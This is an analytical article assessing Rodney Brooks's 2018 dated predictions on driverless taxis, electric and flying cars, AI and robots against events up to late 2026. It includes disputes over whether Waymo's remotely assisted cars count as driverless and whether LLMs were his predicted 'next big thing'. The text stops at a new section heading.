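# Rodney Brooks's Predictions Scorecard: dated forecasts on self-driving cars, AI, robotics and space, 2018 to 2026

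## What Brooks predicted in 2018, why, and how he marks the results

Rodney Brooks is a roboticist who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1984 to 2010 and directed its Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory for ten of those years. He co-founded iRobot, which invented the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and later Rethink Robotics. *Helping robots fit into the human workplace* (Winn, 2026) reports that wheeled robots from his current company, Robust AI, work in warehouses and factories. Brooks therefore has a commercial stake in what people believe about robots, and it sometimes shows in his writing. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) wrote that Robust AI's machines "just work," unlike the taxis of Google's driverless-car company Waymo, which get help from remote staff.

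On January 1, 2018, Brooks posted on his blog a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel. He promised to review them in public every January 1 until 2050. These reviews are his Predictions Scorecard. He has published eight, and the next is due on January 1, 2027.

### What he was answering

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks (2020) recalled the expectations he had wanted to temper. People feared that truck driving, or all manual labor, would soon disappear, and hoped that safe roads and a refuge on Mars would soon arrive. In the original post, Brooks complained that physicists, entrepreneurs and academics could make wild forecasts about AI because nobody held them responsible for being wrong. He dated his own predictions so that he could be held responsible for them. He stopped at 2050 because he would then be 95 and probably too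 tired to keep arguing. He also liked that the number of years covered, 32, is a power of two.

Brooks expected people to dispute his predictions by arguing over definitions. Shortly before, he had tweeted that the first Moon landings were achieved without AI or machine learning. In a much-shared reply, someone objected that the Apollo spacecraft relied on Kalman filtering, a way of estimating a position from noisy measurements, and that this counts as machine learning. Brooks answered that machine learning means using examples to build a representation that the system saves and uses later, whereas a Kalman filter keeps nothing for the next problem. He concluded that people would insist that things he had placed far in the future had already happened, so he tried to define his terms in advance. A flying car, for instance, must be able to go anywhere an ordinary car can, and someone with a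 few hours' training and no pilot's license must be able to take it 100 miles, much of the way in the air, without filing a plan. For driverless cars, he said that his milestones concerned sustainable businesses and that demonstrations would not count.

### His reasoning about timing

Brooks estimates how soon a technology will arrive by how far it has already been developed. If nobody has demonstrated it, even in a laboratory, he considers it a long, long way off, whatever physics permits. If only prototypes exist, it is still a long way off. If versions are already in use at scale and the remaining work is evolutionary, it may arrive before too long.

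Electric cars fall in the last group. An electric car needs a new drivetrain, but after a century of mass production, the brakes, windows, seats, steering and wipers already exist, as do people who know how to make them. Reusable rockets also build on older technology, though they look more revolutionary. Brooks traces their liquid-fuel engines to the German V-2 of the 1940s, vertical landing on jet thrust to a Rolls-Royce test rig of the 1950s, and the steering fins on SpaceX's Falcon boosters to Soviet theory of the same decade. He grants that building either electric cars or reusable rockets at scale is hard and inventive. But he claims that engineers who start with known solutions to most of their problems are more likely to succeed, and that outsiders can estimate the timing with some confidence.

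The hyperloop, a scheme to send passengers in capsules through sealed tubes at hundreds of miles per hour, has no such stock of parts. Its builders would need tubes that stay stable over hundreds of miles while the ground drifts by a centimeter a year, life support inside each capsule, stations that capsules can safely pass without stopping, and a way to rescue a capsule stuck a hundred miles from anywhere. They would also need insurance, rights of way, and passengers willing to sit in a windowless capsule. In 2018 nobody had demonstrated these things or even listed them all. Brooks thought there might be a significant demonstration by 2050 but ruled out a viable passenger service.

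Adoption then adds its own delay, even when the engineering is finished. Brooks's example is IPv6, the successor to the internet's original addressing system, IPv4. IPv4 has room for only about four billion addresses, and by the early 1990s engineers knew that these would run out. They had defined the replacement by 1996. In 2010 the target for switching all traffic was 2012, but IPv4 still carried 99 percent of it in 2014, although no technical obstacle prevented the switch. At the end of 2017 the IPv6 share ranged from under 2 percent to just over 20 percent, depending on the category of traffic. Brooks added that, by his own rules of thumb, IPv6 would have been universal by about 2010, so he knew of a case where his method gave too early a date.

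Schedules also slip during development. SpaceX announced its Falcon Heavy rocket in April 2011 and expected to fly it in 2013, but didn't move one to a launch pad until December 28, 2017, four days before Brooks posted his list.

This is a persuasive account of why forecasts run early, but it gives little guidance on choosing specific dates. "A long way off" could mean 2028 or 2035, so Brooks had to pick the year using his judgment after four decades in the field. He acknowledged that some of that judgment was rough, and after putting progress toward human-level intelligence and physical ability at under 1 percent, he said he had made the figure up.

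In a comment on the 2018 post, a reader pointed out that the world went from the first commercial cell phones to the iPhone X in about 32 years, and asked why the next 32 should not bring a change as large. Brooks replied that cell phones could grow up alongside the old telephone network, so nobody had to give anything up. Driverless cars, as he imagined them, would need their own lanes and districts, so somebody in every city would lose space. This reasoning implies that displacement slows adoption, and that a technology that runs on equipment people already own should spread faster. Accordingly, his 2018 list put laboratory demonstrations of a good conversational agent no earlier than 2023 and deployed systems at 2025, only two years later, because smart speakers were already in people's homes.

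### The same view in 2026

Brooks has restated the argument several times. In August 2026 Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, split it into four processes that people confuse with one another:

- **Research** takes ten to twenty years to get from an idea to a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes far longer. Computational models of neurons date from 1943, the kind now in use from 1960, the breakthrough in image labeling from 2012, and large language models (LLMs, the text-trained networks behind systems such as ChatGPT) from about a decade after that. Once a method works, improvements can arrive every six months or so, and observers mistake that pace for the pace of the whole.
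- **Hype** can move in months. Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025. A year later he could hardly find an AI advertisement there that was about anything else.
- **Deployment at scale** typically takes 20 years or more for software and longer for hardware. He first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German freeway in 1987. In 2026 Waymo had a license for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars.
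- **Reshaping the economy** takes more than 50 years of continuous deployment at scale. His cases include domestic electrification, commercial air travel and the shipping container.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) said that he had been predicting these four speeds all along. The 2018 post does not set them out, so he is partly tidying up his earlier approach in hindsight. His twenty years for software, for example, is hard to reconcile with the two years he once allowed between a laboratory chatbot and widespread use. His main software example also favours his argument, because he follows Linux from 1991 until 2012, when it was adopted by Microsoft, which sold the competing operating system.

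A reader of the August essay asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, perhaps ten years now compared with fifty for the car. Brooks replied that the reader was making the "this time is different" mistake, as people had in every one of the examples, and had no grounds for it beyond a wish to live at a special moment. It is fair to start by presuming that this time is no different, but the question is an empirical one, and Brooks gave no figures on how long recent technologies have taken to spread.

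In November, Brooks (2026) used the history of steam power in *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* to show what can happen to a technology after it succeeds. Steam pumps began draining coal mines at scale in 1712. The next big step came 57 years later, when a condenser separate from the piston made engines efficient enough to run factories. Steam locomotives and steamboats followed, then ships that could cross an ocean at a profit around 1838, and the turbine in 1884. Around 1900 steam stopped being the best answer to new problems. It lost out to other engines in cars and was no use for airplanes, though turbines still generate much of the world's electricity. Brooks argued that neural networks and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) may also stop being the best answer to new problems, and that researchers should work on their successors now because those will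 also take decades to develop.

He did not say when, and wrote that nobody knows. The comparison with steam helps little with dates, because steam kept transforming new industries for nearly two centuries. Steam had also come up in 2018, when a commenter signing himself Yann objected that deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind most recent AI, was like the thermal engine in general and would outlast any particular design, as thermal engines outlasted steam. Brooks replied that he expected the techniques to stay useful and only the hype bubble to burst. In the November essay he goes further and questions how long the techniques themselves will keep solving new problems.

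### Labels and marks

The 2018 list consists of three tables. The one on cars covers driverless taxis and deliveries, special lanes and parking, electric-car sales and flying cars. The table on robotics and AI mixes predictions about opinion, such as when the press would tire of deep learning, with predictions about what robots would be able to do. The space table runs from short tourist hops to a colony on Mars and also takes in the hyperloop. Together they hold 43 predictions. Some carry more than one date, which makes 53 date labels in all, nearly every one of them in one of these forms:

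| Label | Meaning | Example from 2018 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| NET ("no earlier than") | The event will not happen before the stated year | Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales: NET 2027 | The share was under 8.5% in 2025; Brooks marked the label accurate in July 2026 |
| BY | The event will have happened by the end of the stated year | A private company next launches people on a sub-orbital flight: BY 2018 | Virgin Galactic did so on December 13, 2018 |
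| NIML ("not in my lifetime") | The event will not happen before 2050 | Regular hyperloop service between two cities | Brooks marked it settled after the last hyperloop company closed |

When a prediction has both a NET and a BY date, the two set a window for the event. For example, Brooks expected some major city to ban parking and human-driven cars from a sizable area no earlier than 2027 and by 2031. A prediction with only a NET date is easy to satisfy because it comes true even if the event never happens.

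Brooks marks results by coloring the dates, and he gave the fullest key in 2020. Green means accurate. Red means he was too pessimistic, because the event came sooner than he had said it could. Blue means he was too optimistic, as when a BY year passes and the event has not happened. He also reserved a paler blue for NET dates that had correctly turned green but whose events still had not happened years later. That would have been a good refinement, because it separates "not before 2021" from "in 2021 or soon after," which readers easily confuse.

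In January 2025 Brooks added another mark, "hemming and hawing," for events that look like what he predicted but that, in his view, are not what companies had promised. One of his two examples is Waymo's taxis, which appear to drive themselves, although remote staff can give them commands and people disagree about whether that disqualifies them. The other is the aircraft that companies now sell as flying cars, which are electric helicopters that cannot drive on a road. The mark is justified for flying cars because his 2018 definition required a vehicle that works as a car. It is more troubling where no such definition exists, because Brooks then decides after the fact what everyone had meant, and may not use red for a result that another scorer would mark red.

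He also marks some predictions before their dates arrive. In January 2019 he settled his prediction that two paying customers would not fly around the Moon on a Falcon Heavy before 2020, because SpaceX had moved the trip to 2023 and to a larger rocket that was still in development. He settled the electric-car prediction early too, since sales would have had to more than triple within 2026 while manufacturers were cutting production. Calls like these carry little risk. The hyperloop call is riskier because that prediction formally runs to 2050.

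### From the first reviews to July 2026

In January 2020 Brooks called his second review of the predictions boring. Five labels were green, none was red, and he had begun to worry that he had been too optimistic. He also thought opinion had moved toward his, so that dates that in 2018 had seemed absurdly late now seemed obvious.

The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) brought the sixth, from January 2024, to a wider public. It highlighted his warning that another "AI winter," a collapse of interest and funding, might be just around the corner. Brooks had hedged the warning and given it no date, so he never scored it. It has not come true. By November 2026 he was describing neural networks and reinforcement learning as having "tremendous success after success."

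In spring 2025, Brooks added five forecasts in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. They predict whether certain things will happen by January 1, 2036, and unlike the 2018 list, they do not give each event its own year. He first reviewed them in the eighth Scorecard, in January 2026, where he also judged that the 2018 predictions had held up "pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic overall. He credited himself with foreseeing a "next big thing" in AI around 2023, but admitted that he had no idea it would be LLMs. He also said that he had almost included a date for Bitcoin's fall to $200 in the 2018 list, and was glad to have left out a subject he knew nothing about.

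By then most of the near dates had passed, and he announced that he would drop the long tables. He did so in July 2026. In that post he also made seven more early calls, marking labels about six months from their date with one asterisk and those about eighteen months away with two. Six are NET labels that he counts as accurate. The seventh is BY 2026 for sub-orbital tourist flights more often than once a week, on which he conceded that he had been too optimistic. The post's table gives NET 2021 for the first driverless taxi service in a major city, while the 2018 original has NET 2022. This looks like a copying error, so the original is the safer source for checking his record.

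That leaves 19 date labels open, none earlier than 2030. Nine concern cars, seven robotics and AI, and three spaceflight. Five of the 19 are NIML ("not in my lifetime"), which Brooks can confirm only by waiting until 2050 or by judging them before then.

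## Cars: does a taxi with remote human help count as driverless?

In March 2017 Brooks saved a snapshot of a web page that listed executives' forecasts of driverless cars, and he still shows twenty of them on a slide. He wrote in January 2024 that the dates in his own 2018 car predictions were a reaction to this list, and that he had not expected anything on it to arrive on time. Eighteen of the twenty forecasts were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks counted none that had come true, even late. His tally is a little loose, because in 2024 he counted 17 misses and six forecasts not yet due, which makes 23 rather than 20, but the executives were plainly far too early.

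Waymo's progress might make one of these forecasts correct. Daimler's chairman said in 2014 that fully autonomous vehicles could be ready by 2025, and by then Waymo was carrying passengers in five cities. He was right if he meant the whole industry and if a car with remote help qualifies, but wrong if he meant Daimler's own cars. Brooks noted that Daimler had announced a "reality check" on the subject by November 2019. Jaguar Land Rover's forecast of fully autonomous cars by 2024 is harder to defend, because although Waymo's taxis were mostly Jaguars, Waymo supplied the technology that drove them. Brooks can therefore defend his count of zero, though it depends partly on whether a car with remote help counts as driverless, a question that also complicates his own predictions.

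Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made the most ambitious forecast on the slide. In April 2019 he said that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Brooks and the AI investor Kai-Fu Lee agreed on Twitter to eat every Tesla robotaxi they found on the road at the end of that year. Five years after the deadline, Tesla's service in Austin had 30 cars, or perhaps 60, and an employee rode in the front passenger seat of each.

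### The taxi predictions

It was not hard to do better than Musk. Brooks's own dates for driverless taxis are a stiffer test of his judgment:

| What Brooks predicted | Date | What happened | Does remote help affect the mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | NET 2022 | Cruise and Waymo launched services in San Francisco in 2023, without fixed stops | No, unless a suburb counts as a major city |
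| Service in ten major cities | NET 2025 | Waymo had three cities at the end of 2024 and fourteen by September 2026 | No |
| Service in fifty of the hundred biggest cities | NET 2028 | Brooks marked it accurate early, in July 2026 | No |
| Pick-up and drop-off anywhere within an area of a major city | NET 2032 | Waymo offered something very close to this in San Francisco in 2024 | Yes |

In 2019, Waymo began carrying passengers in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, with nobody in the driver's seat. Brooks rejected the service because a remote safety driver watched every ride, the cars did not run in the rain, and at first only a few hundred approved people could use them. His last objection, which is enough by itself, was that few Americans would call Chandler a major city, although it is the 84th largest in the country.

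All these NET dates except 2032 have proved accurate, but Brooks got the order of events wrong. He expected companies to start with marked stops, spread to dozens of cities, and only later let passengers get in and out wherever they liked. Waymo let passengers do so almost anywhere in San Francisco before it had reached five cities.

The order of his predictions followed from his belief that cities would have to make room for driverless cars. In 2018 Brooks predicted that the first freeway lane reserved for them would be the left lane of Highway 101 between San Francisco and Silicon Valley, no earlier than 2021. Waymo's cars now use stretches of the 101 in ordinary traffic. He also expected garages where cars would park themselves and delivery vehicles limited to a few suitable streets, both no earlier than 2023, and lanes where cars would communicate and drive close together, no earlier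 than 2024. He thought the turning point would come when a major city banned parking and human drivers, which he expected by 2031. In July 2026 Brooks wrote that no city, except perhaps Singapore, had given this any thought, and that the date was in "grave danger."

In January 2025 Brooks argued that sensors built into roads and shared by all cars would have cost far less per car, and that governments dropped the idea because companies falsely promised cars that needed no new infrastructure. He may be right about the cost, but Waymo has since opened in several more cities without special lanes, which is evidence against his 2018 view of how driverless cars would arrive.

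### The argument over remote help

In January 2025 Brooks wrote that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted for no earlier than 2032, which made it eight years early. He withheld full credit because people help the cars remotely and because the cars are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop. The 2032 date appears twice in that row of his table, possibly so that he could give it two colors. In July 2026 he left the prediction out of his count of open predictions and put Waymo under "hemming and hawing," so he considers the matter settled but has not conceded it outright.

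When a car meets a situation it cannot resolve, it contacts a person in an operations center. That person looks at images from the car's cameras and sends back an instruction, such as to move into the next lane and go around a parked truck. Brooks accepts that this person does not work the steering wheel, brakes or accelerator. The instruction overrides some of the car's own decisions, and the car then carries it out.

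Brooks raised his objection before Waymo succeeded, which counts in his favor. In a comment dated January 2019, which he reprinted a year later, he wrote that a truly driverless service must have "no human driver in the vehicle, or even operating it remotely." But he attached the comment to a different prediction, a year after he published the list, and a person who answers a car's request for help is not obviously operating the car. The original 2018 prediction contains no condition about remote help.

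He also appeals to Level 4, the grade of automation at which a car needs no human to take over within set places and conditions. Brooks says that everyone implicitly meant this in 2018, and that a car that calls for help falls somewhat short of it. But under the 2021 edition of SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels, a car that receives only remote assistance can still be Level 4. The standard distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person gives information or advice while the automated system does all the driving, from remote driving, in which a person steers or brakes in real time.

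A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 gave Brooks better evidence. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person first. That day they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind. Waiting cars blocked intersections until Waymo paused the service. Brooks concluded that the company had too few people on duty for perhaps a thousand cars. In a statement he quotes, Waymo blamed a backlog of requests but also said that the cars send them only occasionally, so the 7,000 figure can't be used to work out how many crossings needed a human.

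The incident does show that a whole fleet can stall when its helpers are overloaded, which does not happen to taxis with their own drivers. Brooks asks what would happen after an earthquake, when the phone network might also fail and the helpers would be worried about their own safety. Waymo responded to the power cut by giving its cars more information about outages so that they could act more decisively. Brooks sees this as removing a safety feature, but the change also suggests that Waymo can make the cars less dependent on people by improving the software.

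One of his less persuasive examples is that Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for tasks such as closing a door a passenger left open. This adds to the cost of running a taxi, but it has little to do with whether the car can drive.

Much depends on how often the cars request help, and Brooks's evidence on this is weak. In January 2025 he estimated that they did so every one to two miles, based on reports he did not name. A year later he wrote that people believed it was every few miles. Neither figure comes from Waymo. He may have carried the estimate over from Cruise, General Motors' former taxi company, which admitted in 2023 that people intervened a few percent of the time. Brooks commented then that, without a clear statement from Waymo, one had to assume the same of its cars.

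Readers have attacked Brooks on this point. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one accused him in January 2026 of "heavy handed rules lawyering" and cited Waymo's reports to California, which show about 10,000 miles per disengagement in 2024. Another replied that a disengagement means a return to full manual control, so remote advice does not count as one, and that companies closely guard the figure for advice. The critic, who had not known this, then found a press report that Cruise's cars had needed help about every five miles, and agreed that Waymo would not qualify as Level 4 either if its cars needed help every 10 to 20 minutes.

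A year earlier, in a thread on the same forum, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), a reader called Animats argued that passengers would notice if the car kept stopping to wait for an answer, and that many videos show hours of riding with no sign of this. This is a good argument against frequent long waits, though passengers could easily miss a quick answer. Regular figures from Waymo on remote help would settle most of the dispute. A newspaper column on ArcaMax quotes the company's website as describing technology that is "always in control from pickup to destination." That may be accurate, since remote staff advise the car rather than control it, but the description leaves out the advice.

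Brooks has a stronger, financial reason to care about remote help. A driverless taxi is attractive because nobody has to pay a driver, and every helper reduces that saving. One reader in the 2025 thread replied that factories automated profitably once a single operator could run eight machines. That seems right, and it means the ratio of helpers to cars matters more than whether there are any helpers. Brooks could have withheld credit on financial grounds, since his milestones required sustainable businesses and Waymo has not shown that it makes a profit. In January 2023, he thought self-driving taxis were "decades away from profitability," according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones on Crypto, Metaverse, Robots* (2023).

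Brooks was too pessimistic here by about eight years, even if he relies more on the prediction's wording about stops. Waymo chooses where to pick him up, and it sometimes lets him out half a block from his house, even in the rain. But half a block is a small shortfall, since the prediction was about a taxi that takes people where they want to go within a limited area.

Brooks's own later ruling supports the same conclusion. In July 2026 he decided that services with remote operators would count toward the fifty-city prediction, because the world had changed. He excluded only cars with a safety driver in a front seat. The ruling was generous but didn't affect his score, since Waymo was nowhere near fifty cities. If he applied the same rule to the NET 2032 prediction, he would have to mark it red.

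### Waymo, Zoox and Tesla at the end of 2026

Brooks's early call on fifty cities still looks safe, though by a smaller margin than he described. He reasoned that Waymo would finish 2026 with ten cities and would then need five times as many within a year. But Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported that openings in Denver, San Diego and Tampa had already brought it to fourteen in September. The strict count may be higher, because Brooks's prediction concerns the hundred biggest cities and Waymo's Bay Area service also reaches San Jose, which is one of them. Even so, Waymo would need to add about 36 cities in 2027 to reach fifty, after adding nine in 2026.

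Waymo is also expanding service in the cities where it already operates. In October it opened the service to anyone with the app in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (*From the road*, 2026). Two weeks later, Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026) described extensions in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area. Brooks had pointed out in January that Waymo had made no promises about cities with heavy snow. Denver, which is one of those cities, is now beginning its first winter of public service.

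Waymo's fleet has roughly doubled in a year. An estimate Brooks cited for August 2025 adds up to about 1,800 cars in five cities, and in 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000, according to Newsradio WOOD 1300's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026). The company had stopped using freeways in May because several cars had driven into sections closed for construction, according to Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). After about two months and a software update, it returned to freeways in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Remote advice had not prevented a fairly basic error, but Waymo fixed it across the fleet in a few weeks, which no one could do with human drivers.

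Brooks wrote in January 2025 that the promise of cars safer than human drivers was "not holding up with real data." His evidence does not show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Most of it concerned other companies, including an electric-car maker whose software switched itself off just before crashes, and Cruise, whose taxis froze when a collision looked likely. His evidence against Waymo was a federal investigation into collisions with objects such as gates, chains and parked vehicles. He also wrote that he mostly felt safe in a Waymo and sometimes felt less safe with an Uber driver.

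In one of the five forecasts he added in 2025, Brooks wrote that Waymo and Amazon's Zoox would determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the US, that "no one else matters," and that the rate of human intervention would be the key metric because it determines profit. He had just seen the failure of Cruise, the first company to run a regular service in the center of a major city. In 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit the person and dragged them about 20 feet. General Motors suspended the service, then shut it down in December 2024 after spending about $10 billion.

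The half of the forecast about Waymo has held up well. In January 2025 Brooks gave the company two years to succeed, and said that if it failed, the idea of taxis with remote help would be dead for a decade or two. Those two years are almost over, and Waymo has gone from three cities to fourteen, though it has yet to show a profit.

The second company, Zoox, is less convincing. Its vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals, and at the end of 2025 it gave free rides to approved applicants in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. By July 2026 Zoox covered more of San Francisco, but Brooks wrote that it was "still not really available to the public." A company at that stage might still matter a great deal by 2036, but so might one that Brooks left out.

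In January 2026 Brooks called Tesla's taxi service a facade and wrote that the company was "not on a path to becoming a real service." Musk had promised 500 cars in Austin and expansion to six more cities by the end of 2025, and delivered neither. In July 2026 Brooks still described Tesla's taxis as cars with a human in the front or in a chase car behind. But Lambert reported that by late October Tesla's Robotaxi zone in Houston, one of the six cities, covered about 250 square miles. The size of a zone doesn't show how many cars serve it or how much supervision they need, and Lambert stresses that Waymo runs with nobody in the driver's seat. Still, Tesla now has more of a service than Brooks allowed for in January.

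Tesla may also have cheaper cars. A commenter on Hacker News put Waymo's Jaguars at over $150,000 each, its next generation at $75,000, and Tesla's robotaxis at under $35,000, and guessed that vehicles and maintenance cost more than human intervention. If these rough numbers are anywhere near right, Brooks may have picked the wrong key metric, and Tesla could matter even if its cars need more human help. The forecast has nine years to run, and "no one else matters" is the part most likely to fail.

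### Electric cars and flying cars

Brooks was right that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of US sales before 2027, but he was too optimistic about the trend. Enthusiasts had called him a pessimist for that prediction. The battery-electric share rose from 5.3 percent in early 2022 to 8.9 percent in the third quarter of 2024, then fell below 8 percent in the first half of 2025. It jumped to 10.5 percent that summer because buyers rushed to use a federal tax credit that ended on September 30.

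Brooks estimated in January 2025 that electric cars' share of sales was doubling every four to five years, which would bring it to 30 percent in the early to middle 2030s. In July 2026 he thought that high gas prices from the war with Iran might raise the share, but by no more than a percentage point or two. He now calls his forecast of 30 percent no earlier than 2027 "wildly optimistic." He predicts that essentially all cars sold will be electric no earlier than 2038. Brooks attributes the pace mainly to national policy. Norway taxes gasoline cars heavily, and 89 percent of the cars sold there in 2024 were fully electric.

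Brooks's predictions about flying cars have held so far. He predicted that no US resident, however rich, could buy one before 2036, that they would not make up 0.01 percent of US cars (about 26,000) before 2042, and that they would not reach 0.1 percent in his lifetime. Investors have instead funded electric helicopters meant to serve as air taxis. One research firm had projected $1.5 billion in worldwide revenue from these taxis for 2025, but Brooks says the actual figure was zero.

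The most likely threat to the NET 2036 forecast is a flying vehicle that can also drive on roads. In January 2026 a Hacker News commenter said the forecast was about to fail because the company Alef had started making one. Others replied that no video showed it changing from driving to flying, and that it would initially be limited to about 25 miles per hour on public roads. At that speed it could not use the freeway, so it would not meet Brooks's 2018 definition of a flying car.

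## AI and robots: what the forecasts caught and what they missed

Brooks's table on robotics and AI is harder to score than the one on cars, because several of its predictions are about opinion rather than machines, and others depend on words such as "dexterous" that he never defined.

### The "next big thing"

In 2018 Brooks predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He added that someone was already working on it and that papers about it existed. He now says the next big thing was LLMs and the key paper was "Attention Is All You Need", which appeared in June 2017 and introduced the transformer, the network design that LLMs use. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, a month before the predicted period began, but Brooks dates general acceptance to 2023 and admits he was lucky with the year. Around the start of 2023 he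 still thought the next big thing might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

This mark is questionable because LLMs are a form of deep learning. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that they are built on the same sorts of networks, with many more layers. He had already noted in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (May 2025) that the promises made for both technologies rely on deep learning. Read literally, the prediction has not come true, and a successor to deep learning has until the end of 2027 to appear.

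Brooks's best defense is his 2018 reply to a commenter named Yann, in which he said he had meant the hype and not the technique. The commenter was evidently Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. In the same reply, Brooks predicted a new "poster child" for the power of AI and proposed testing this by whether applicants to the top graduate schools mentioned it more often than deep learning. Nobody seems to have counted the applications, but LLMs have plainly become the poster child, so the prediction deserves its mark if it is judged as one about fashion.

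LeCun also suggested replacing "deep learning" with "supervised learning," which means training on examples that people have labeled. If Brooks had agreed, he would not have needed to defend his prediction, because LLMs get most of their ability from predicting the next word in unlabeled text.

Brooks also predicted that by 2020 the popular press would start running stories that the era of deep learning was over. A few skeptical articles would be enough to make this forecast correct, even if the articles were wrong. But the forecast was a poor guide to the technology, since anyone who believed such articles would have given up on deep learning in 2020, the year OpenAI released GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

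### Memory and "point solutions"

Brooks judged his chatbot prediction more harshly. He had predicted the deployment in 2025 of conversational agents that carry long-term context and do not easily fall into recognizable patterns. In January 2024 he judged that ChatGPT met the second condition but had no lasting memory, only a buffer holding the current conversation. Two years later he marked the prediction as too optimistic. He thought an LLM would need some memory of past episodes, and probably continuous updating of the model itself.

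Brooks may have conceded too much. OpenAI began letting ChatGPT remember facts about its users in 2024, and in April 2025 it let the chatbot draw on past conversations. Anthropic and Google have added similar features, so by 2026 an ordinary assistant could pick up a subject from months before. The software retrieves notes or old text and adds them to the model's input. The model doesn't learn from the exchange, and it can miss things that a friend would remember. But Brooks's 2018 wording required long-term context, not a model that keeps learning. It also didn't require an agent that "talks like it understands the flow of human worlds," which he added in 2026. By the original wording, 2025 looks about right. The condition about patterns is now more doubtful, since many readers can recognize phrases that chatbots overuse.

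His 2018 view of AI as a whole has held up much worse. Brooks wrote that no general intelligence would suddenly do all sorts of things that humans can do, and that there would be "point solutions for a long, long time to come." A single model now does work that would once have needed many separate systems. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) noted that LLMs could already solve gold-medal problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The first time Brooks used ChatGPT, it made up Apple library calls. By January 2026 he saw "real progress" in coding assistants, though he called their field narrow, which is an odd description of programming, since nearly every other field uses it.

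The same models are now used to control robots, Brooks's own field. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) credits GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with a jump in robot control. LLMs hold the top two places on Playground's index, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test that the single-purpose AI systems of 2018 could not have taken, in which language models operate a simulated humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practices a task five times, then is tested on ten new scenes with only the notes and code it wrote.

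Nobody can test Brooks's made-up figure of under 1 percent. But he also wrote that there were "no real intellectual ideas yet" for getting to 5 percent, when the transformer paper was six months old. That claim is hard to reconcile with the credit he takes for predicting that the key idea was already in print.

None of his predictions covered writing, programming or mathematics, and only the one about a conversational agent concerned language. Even if they had all come true, the table would have left out most of what AI learned to do in the following eight years, just as his space table left out the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9.

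### Robots in homes and on doorsteps

| What Brooks predicted | Date | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A robot that can get around just about any US home, with its steps and clutter | Lab demo NET 2026; expensive product NET 2030; affordable product NET 2035 | Brooks counted no demo as of July 2026; product dates open |
| A robot that physically helps the elderly with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | NET 2028 | Marked accurate early, in July 2026 |
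| A robot that carries a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | Lab demo NET 2025; deployed NET 2028 | Brooks counted no plausible demo; marked the 2028 date accurate early |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Open |

Every AI and robotics date Brooks has settled is a "no earlier than" (NET) date, so slow progress could only help his score. In July 2026 he wrote that no laboratory had solidly demonstrated even one of the elder-care tasks, and that people now aged 40 to 65 will mostly lack carers at the end of their lives. He also described the 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots as "in real danger," which makes sense only if he treats them as estimates of when the robots will arrive, as well as NET dates.

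Brooks's mark on home navigation depends on excluding small four-legged robots. In January 2026 he wrote that no laboratory had shown a home robot that could navigate clutter and deal with even a single step. He did not count the small four-legged robots because, he said, their flailing legs make them unsafe around children and they can only scramble. But his 2018 prediction set no condition about safety or usefulness, and scrambling over steps is a way to navigate. He gives better reasons elsewhere in the same post, where he says that four-legged robots are wider than people and still slip. Those reasons add no conditions after the fact, because the original wording included narrow paths and clutter.

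In July Brooks also complained that the "homes" in humanoid demonstrations were movie sets with wide, clear walkways. Two months later Figure, a California maker of humanoids, published results from 30 homes unfamiliar to its robots. The tasks included tidying living rooms and making beds. A robot can do these without climbing a step, so the results do not fully match his prediction. If they count as the lab demo he predicted, they arrived in the first year he allowed.

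Robotic package delivery has progressed less. Brooks cites a 2019 film of a humanoid getting out of a van and climbing three steps to leave a package, and he thinks the industry is not much closer to doing even that in practice. Food-delivery robots do not qualify, because one person loads the robot, the customer unloads it, and a remote operator stands by.

The open predictions will be harder to settle. When a reader asked in 2018 how to define a dexterous hand, Brooks replied, "I'll know a dexterous robot when I shake hands with it!" Another reader thought people could have a pet-like experience with a robot within five years, because it only has to *seem* as attentive as a dog. In reply, Brooks mainly discussed how well dogs use their paws and mouths. He also predicted an AI system with an "ongoing existence" at the level of a mouse no earlier than 2030, and said he would need a new blog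 post to explain it. People could point to assistants that remember earlier days and claim that such a system arrived before 2030.

### Can robots learn dexterity from video?

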